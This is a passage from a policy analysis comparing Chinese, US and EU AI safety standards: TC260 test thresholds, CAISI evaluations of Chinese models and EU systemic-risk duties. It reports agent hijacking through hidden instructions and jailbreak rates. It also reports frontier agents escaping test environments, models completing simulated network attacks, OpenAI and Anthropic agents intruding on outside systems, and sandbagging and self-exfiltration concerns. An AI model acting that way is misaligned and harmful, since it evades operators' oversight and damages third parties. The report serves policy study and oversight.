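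According to OhmyNews' commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an appendix on agents recommends that operators give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a human approve high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. Companies could adopt these ordinary security practices without waiting for better science. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) describes the measures in version 3.0 as recommendations, so the more detailed account of the danger does not by itself create a duty.

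### The generative AI test

The generative AI requirements are much more specific. TC260-003 sets out the full procedure behind the list of 31 risks and the 90 percent mark. GB/T 45654 kept both the list and the mark. The table gives the figures in TC260-003.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
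| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |
| Each source of training data | No fixed number | No more than 5 percent unlawful or harmful |
| All training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| All training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |

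The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates core socialist values, such as inciting separatism or subverting state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate for services such as medical advice. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others.

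A developer could pass the first refusal test by building a model that refuses anything political. The second test prevents this by using ordinary questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, along with subjects such as gender and health. The model may decline no more than 15 of 300 such questions, so it must discuss these subjects without giving an answer that breaks the rules, which is much harder than refusing.

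With 1,000 answers, the main test separates good models from bad ones fairly well. If a model's true rate of unacceptable answers is 8 percent, it will pass about 99 times in 100, and if the rate is 12 percent, about three times in 100. (This treats the questions as independent random draws.)

The test is much worse at detecting failures concentrated in one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on a single risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. Adding biological weapons to the list as a thirty-second risk would do little unless the drafters also set a separate pass mark for it.

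The company also writes the test questions. TC260 sets the categories and the minimum numbers of questions but not the wording, so two developers can both report 93 percent using question banks of very different difficulty. The standard sets a pass mark but does not fully meet the level below that on the five-level scale, because another tester could not reproduce the result without the company's question bank.

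TC260-003 requires a company to sample each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is unlawful or harmful. After collection, the company must check the material again and must not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. The combined data passes if people checking 4,000 items find no more than 160 unacceptable. These rules do little about weapons, because most of the biology and chemistry that could help an attacker comes from lawful textbooks and journals, which would pass the checks with almost no unacceptable items. Framework 1.0 asks developers to exclude sensitive weapons data, but TC260-003 has no corresponding test.

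### The labelling standard

TC260's labelling standard, GB 45438, is mandatory and took effect on 1 September 2025 together with government labelling measures. It addresses the risk that people will mistake AI-generated content for real content. Services must add a visible or audible label to this content and a hidden one to the file's metadata.

Some requirements are precise enough that anyone can check them by examining the output, without evaluating the model. The height of label text on an image must be at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay visible for at least two seconds. For audio, a company can use a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

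### Where the pass marks fall

| Document | Strictest clause | Weapons knowledge | Loss of control | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Named | Named | Named | Nobody |
| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 | Pass mark set, for political and other banned content | Named at most | Named at most | In practice, companies that need to register a service |
| Labelling standard | Pass mark set, for the form of the label | Absent | Absent | Services that generate content or distribute it |

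TC260-003 mentions frontier risks separately from its list of 31 risks. It requires providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the requirement to "pay close attention" doesn't specify any assessment or record, so a company could comply without doing anything an inspector could see.

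This fits poorly with the dilution view. An international committee that agreed only to a vague clause on weapons would not be watering down a stricter Chinese requirement, because China has not published one. TC260 reached the highest level of the scale within a year of ChatGPT entering China's policy debate, but for the harm the government most wanted to control. Sheehan and Singer call political content the core driver of China's binding AI rules.

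Chinese priorities and the state of the science both help explain the gap. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control as a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer add that measurement is immature everywhere and that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's. Testing has since begun to catch up. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 could adopt the benchmark, but it binds no developer until a standard or a regulator refers to it.

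### Diplomacy or a domestic roadmap

The framework's recommendations could indicate future Chinese requirements or be mainly a message to foreign governments. Sheehan and Singer favour the first reading. They note that standards followed the framework's first version, and that China used the UN meetings after the release of 2.0 to present a separate initiative on spreading the use of AI. They conclude that abroad China is leading by example without preparing for any particular agreement.

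Their point about the standards is weaker than it looks, because the framework cannot have caused either one. TC260-003 came out seven months before Framework 1.0, and TC260 published the draft labelling standard in the same month as the framework, so work on that draft must have started earlier. But the framework did record work already under way in China, which supports the domestic reading in a different way.

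Official publicity gives more support to the diplomatic reading. Lin's (2025) *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, presented 2.0 as a guideline for the world. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, emphasised different but compatible points to different readers. In his Chinese-language explainer, which Sheehan and Singer cite, he treated the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important updates. In China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, he described 2.0 as a step towards international norms and evidence of China's willingness to cooperate.

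Version 3.0 was more closely linked to diplomacy. ETV Bharat reported that a foreign ministry spokesman cited it a day after its release, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings, and that Xi Jinping was about to meet Donald Trump in Washington. The text also gives a role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The release date proves little about the link, because TC260 has released every version in the same week of September.

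If the framework is mainly domestic, rivalry is a poor explanation for why China wrote it, but rivalry still affected its contents. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both list foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Version 1.0 proposes more open-source sharing and joint chip development in response. According to OhmyNews, the principles in version 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Clauses like these prevent none of the harms usually associated with AI safety, and American negotiators probably wouldn't accept them in a shared text.

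Rivalry may also have made Chinese officials take some frontier risks more seriously. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. Earlier that month a senior official at the internet regulator had called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The risk is not limited to American models. Researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. It is not yet clear whether China's mandatory standard on agents will address this concern with a test that a developer can fail.

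## What changed when the United States moved from "safety" to "security"

While TC260 was adding frontier risks to its framework, the US government was removing the word "safety" from the names of its institutions. The work changed less than the new names suggest. Officials stopped working on bias and other social harms, kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and began testing Chinese models.

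### The documents, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of such models to report their safety test results. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and AI's effects on workers. Days later, Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute as part of NIST. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would work to reduce the risks of models, focusing on watermarks that help people tell synthetic content from real content.

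Competition was already part of the institute's work under Biden. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presented the taskforce as a way to maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology.

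President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 3 June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also evaluate "adversary AI systems", resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". That last goal fits poorly with a committee like SC 42, where the United States has one of 51 votes.

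In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan also called for the government to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as quoted in a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026).

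In 2026, NIST's consortium of outside organisations, founded in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, became the NIST AI Consortium. Later that year, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The consortium became the NIST SI Consortium, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

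### Executive Order 14409

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of work on frontier models. They only have to consult NIST. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

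Only cyber capability decides whether a model is covered, so the scheme would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer of a covered model may still release it without sharing it first, because the order rules out any licence or permit. On the five-level scale, the NSA has a test and a threshold but no pass mark, and no standards committee can adopt the test while it stays classified.

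The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. It adds that the government's voluntary review scheme could miss risks if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short. The government has not always relied on consent, though. The paper notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

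CAISI kept its own access to models. Tanner and colleagues report that it agreed to pre-release evaluations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new scheme would connect to that work. By October the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

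### Dropped, kept and added

| Harm | Under Biden | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Covered by the 2023 order | Absent from CAISI's remit |
| Misleading content | An early focus of the institute, through watermarking | Absent, apart from propaganda in Chinese models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered by the order and the taskforce | Kept in CAISI's remit, absent from Order 14409 |
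| Cyberattacks | Covered by the order and the taskforce | Kept, and the only criterion in Order 14409 |
| Loss of control | Covered by the order | Absent from the 2025 remit, back in guidance from October 2026 |
| Risks from Chinese models | No published tests | A task in its own right |

The weapons work has changed the least. NIST reported in May 2026 that the taskforce had grown under CAISI to include more than ten agencies. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with the centre under a partnership that began in February 2025, before the institute changed its name.

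DualChem has 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale wanted to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a user could do alone. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested answered accurately about half the time, and the best did so roughly 67 percent of the time. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, but this also means that a foreign laboratory cannot repeat the test.

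NIST's work on bias has had no comparable successor. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest addition to the old institute's work. The table covers the five it published between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

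| Model and date of report | Capability | Safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks | Most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of malicious requests after a jailbreak, against 8 percent for US models | Repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
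| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Not reported | Matched about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Behind leading US models on cyber, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Did not block offensive cyber work | Not reported |

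NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey the attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

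The DeepSeek V4 evaluation used a method from school testing, called item response theory. CAISI assumed that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It estimated both values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields, then converted capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

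V4 Pro solved 97 percent of problems on one mathematics benchmark, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5, but only an estimated 32 percent of hacking challenges, against 71 percent. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag therefore depends on how much weight each field gets, and CAISI weighted all five equally. It had at least committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

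Safeguards were a larger part of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it.

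The joint test of Kimi K3 used a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and a 32-step attack path. Evaluators gave the model initial access, and it completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting.

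### Objections to the tests

Politicians have drawn stronger conclusions from the tests than CAISI has. When Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's caveat that its measurements had known limitations and did not show that any model was better overall. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI", which a Chinese expert in SC 42 would be unlikely to accept as the starting point for a shared test.

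The comparison of safeguards also has a design problem. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, but reached the American models through cloud services with their additional filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that testing through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. Its choice is reasonable for a buyer who plans to run the downloaded model, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, but it is a less fair way to compare how carefully the companies protect their products.

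Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, made nearly the opposite complaint, that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship even though the Action Plan had asked for them. Both 2025 evaluations had covered the subject, but none of the 2026 evaluations in the table reported on it. His letter also cites press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing its assessments. By November the centre had stopped publishing them altogether, though it continued to publish guidance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

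CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. An agency that wanted only to discredit Chinese products would have had little reason to include either result, so it would be wrong to dismiss the evaluations as propaganda. However, Chinese laboratories cannot check several of the safeguard tests because those tests are private.

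### After the agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its models. Neither case involved a foreign adversary. On 29 September leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

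Loss of control then returned to federal guidance under the name "SI control incident". On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. An SI control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them.

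This definition covers agents that break their limits unprompted, but not agents that an attacker has hijacked. Breaking out of a test environment to raise a score is a control incident, while stealing passwords because of an instruction hidden in an email is not. The agencies have kept the old distinction between safety and security, though they no longer call the first kind of problem "safety".

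National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the measures. Developers should give agents as little access as possible, limit network connections to an approved list, and be able to stop an agent quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should assess the risks before a training run or evaluation, and start only when their leaders are satisfied. These practices are much more detailed than NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI but equally voluntary, so they also remain at "named" on the five-level scale.

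*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues from the security industry's side that the guidance leaves outside victims exposed. One of the ten practices asks organisations to coordinate with affected parties, but Hugging Face's position in a similar attack would still depend on whether the company responsible chose to follow that practice.

The incidents probably did more to change the focus of this work than to start it. The Action Plan had already called for NIST to include AI in its incident-response guidance, and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, more than 400 people took part, and some warned that agents could fail faster than human responders could react.

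CAISI had also worked on agents before the incidents, mainly on hijacking. NIST launched an agent standards initiative early in 2026 and describes its aims as confident adoption, secure operation on users' behalf, and interoperability. An agent that disobeys its developer does not clearly fall under any of these aims, which may be why the October guidance had to define a new kind of incident.

The most recent guidance returns to weapons and other misuse, now with a focus on measurement. On 24 November the centre released a draft on evaluating uplift and asked for comments by 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A common method could give companies' claims about marginal risk the shared baseline they lack. A standards committee could eventually base a test clause on such a method, but not on the NSA's classified benchmark.

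### Does a narrower remit make better standards?

Defenders of the change can point to the word "demonstrable", because evaluators can count how many exploits a model builds or how many malicious requests it answers, but still disagree about what makes a hiring system fair. Biological, chemical and cyber risks are also the ones that could kill or harm the most people, and rival governments seem most likely to agree on them. The centre has to choose what to work on because its budget is small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

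The lobbying firm BGR calls the voluntary approach "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, was more critical of how much the executive order leaves to companies, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

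Critics of the narrower remit can reasonably reply that a harm becomes demonstrable partly because someone funds the work of measuring it, so an agency that stops studying discrimination will have less evidence of it. Choosing which risks to prioritize too early is also dangerous. Commerce left loss of control out of its list of examples in June 2025, and 13 months later it was the government's most urgent AI problem. The phrase "such as" left CAISI free to work on other risks, but a short list still influences where a small staff spends its time.

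The more serious objection concerns neutrality. CAISI is American industry's main contact in government, defends it against foreign regulation, and evaluates its Chinese competitors. These roles may make it hard to persuade other countries to adopt CAISI's measurements, even if they are sound. White House control would make this harder. According to CNA, which cites The Information, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more money and influence.

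Defenders of the narrower remit are right that it still covers the most dangerous misuse risks and has produced usable tests for them, but it has not produced a public standard with a pass mark.

### China or domestic politics

Rivalry with China explains what officials added better than what they dropped. The tests of Chinese models and the goal of dominating international standards make little sense without it. The deletions concern diversity, misinformation and climate change, on which Democrats and Republicans disagree, and removing them gives the United States no obvious advantage over China. Lutnick's complaint about censorship was also aimed at the previous administration.

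The timing also suggests that the change of president mattered. The rivalry was already strong in November 2024, when the AI Safety Institute was citing American leadership to justify its work, so it cannot by itself explain why the policy changed in 2025. Britain made a similar change in February 2025, although it is not competing with China for the lead in AI. It renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is only partial evidence that such a change can happen without rivalry, because Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington.

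Rivalry and domestic opposition to regulation are hard to separate in the history of Order 14409. Trump was due to sign a longer version on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a blog post (binarybreakaway, 2026), quotes Trump as saying that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He signed the shorter order 12 days later. Fear of losing ground may have helped weaken the text, but the argument took place inside the president's own circle, and opponents of regulation would have had reasons to object even without a foreign competitor.

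Domestic quarrels also disrupted CAISI. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. According to Khanna's letter, many people believe the cause was the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. This turnover did not help the United States compete with China, and Khanna argued that it made Chinese models harder to assess.

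Some members of Congress want CAISI to depend less on the administration of the day. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

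## What the EU requires for systemic risk and whether others follow it

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of frontier models through its provisions on systemic risk, whereas American rules for such models mostly depend on the companies' consent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the law defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

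### Which models and which duties

According to the law firm Steptoe, a model comes under these rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

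A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips would reach it in under 12 days, a run that is beyond most universities but routine for a large AI company.

Developers can count operations before a model is finished, but they have to test the model to learn its capabilities. However, the count doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer with efficient methods might match a frontier model using 5 × 10^24 operations and fall outside the presumption. The systemic-risk rules would then apply only if the Commission designated the model.

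| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 51 | Sets the two routes and the 10^25 presumption |
| 52 | Makes developers notify the Commission within two weeks; lets them argue that their model does not carry systemic risk |
| 53 | Requires technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| 54 | Makes developers from outside the EU appoint a representative there |
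| 55 | Requires model evaluation, including adversarial tests; reduction of systemic risks; incident reports; and protection against cyberattack |

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission's *Article 53* confirms that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a limit that matters most to Chinese companies.

Article 55 requires a process and specifies no test. The detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice.

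### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter for the most advanced models. Nine independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted it. A company that signs the chapter must first write a framework explaining how it will judge and reduce risk. The company must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk.

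The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or privacy.

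The company must then analyze the risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough for these estimates. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a plausible attacker would, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

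The company decides whether the risk is acceptable using tiers it sets in advance. Each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The company also adds a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced that risk.

CSET points out that companies choose their own acceptable level but cannot adjust it when a release is due. Suppose two developers count how many of 100 novices complete a difficult step in growing a pathogen with a model's help, and one sets its limit at 20 and the other at 40. If 30 succeeded, the model would be unacceptable at the first company and acceptable at the second, and both could be following the Code. The chapter therefore stays at "process required" on the five-level scale, although each signatory has to set something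 like its own pass mark.

No American or Chinese committee member had a vote on this text, so rivalry is a poor explanation for the missing common limit. Immature science and the companies' own preferences explain it better. The chapter describes the choice of effective methods as "an evolving challenge".

Independent outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless the company searches and finds nobody qualified or the model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The Code lets a newer model serve as a reference only if it has been through the full assessment itself, which largely prevents risk from building up unnoticed through a series of small increases. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and cannot normally delay their findings by more than 30 working days.

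The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as its agents hacking another firm, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The security measures must at least stop insiders and outside teams of about ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. Insiders include the model itself, so the company must isolate it from systems it could use to copy itself out. State hackers are not on the minimum list, but companies must add any other attackers they expect.

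The Code's security commitment exempts any model weaker than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Foreign competitors can therefore change which models the commitment covers. Each time a Chinese company publishes a stronger open model, more American and European models become exempt.

### Who signed and who refused

Arab48, an Arabic news site, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories to the Code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. The first list of signatories,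 in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission in another adequate way that it meets them. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

xAI's choice suggests that safety was not the part American companies most disliked. Its objection was to copyright and to the rest of the Act, and it accepted the duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in full.

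### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies can be fined for misleading answers and that the AI Office can evaluate a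 model itself if the answers are insufficient.

The Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's agent intrusions. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a press report, which he had not verified, that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents the Office judged inadequate. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' answers arrived on 24 November.

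In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned AI companies in September (quoted in KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

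Whether the Act covers these incidents at all is disputed. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and four members of the European Parliament argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

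The Commission has a reasonable case. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the exemption would not clearly protect a test of a model already on sale. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. But a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of a law, so a court may have to decide. The AI Office had also published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

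The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the AI Office as a whole employed about 125 in October. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this far too few.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define "risk" differently, so following the international standard may satisfy less of the Act than companies might expect. The standard follows ISO's general guidance on risk management, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and each organisation sets its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harms it covers are those to health, safety and fundamental rights.

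Suppose a new feature would earn a company €5 million a year but has a 1 percent annual chance of causing an incident that would cost the company €2 million and other people €500 million. Measured against the company's financial objectives, the feature looks clearly worthwhile, because the company's expected loss is only €20,000 a year. But the expected loss to other people is €5 million a year, and the company's profit does not offset it.

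A conscientious company could make protecting the public one of its objectives and reach the same answer under both definitions. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 must also assess effects on individuals and society. But each organisation decides how much weight to give those effects, and one that gives them little can still have a well-run management system.

The difference has little to do with rivalry. ISO and IEC's guide to writing safety standards, which product committees use, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, in almost the same words as the Act. SC 42 instead took its definition from the family of standards about running organisations, a natural choice for a management standard. That makes the text harder to use for a law about products, which is probably one reason JTC 21 is writing its own risk management standard.

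An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a developer a useful start on compliance but no legal presumption of it. The Code lets signatories rely on international standards only "to the extent they cover the provisions" of the chapter.

| Duty for a model with systemic risk | What the certificate helps to show | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | The company has named roles and internal audits | Give someone independent of product development charge of monitoring systemic risk |
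| Assess risk | The company has a procedure for assessing risk | Assess the four named risks by probability and severity of harm |
| Decide on release | The company records its decisions | Fix measurable tiers in advance and hold back a model with unacceptable risk |
| Get outside evaluation | An outside auditor has examined the organisation | Have independent experts test the model |
| Report incidents | The company has a procedure for handling incidents | Notify the AI Office within two to 15 days |

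### Do EU rules spread?

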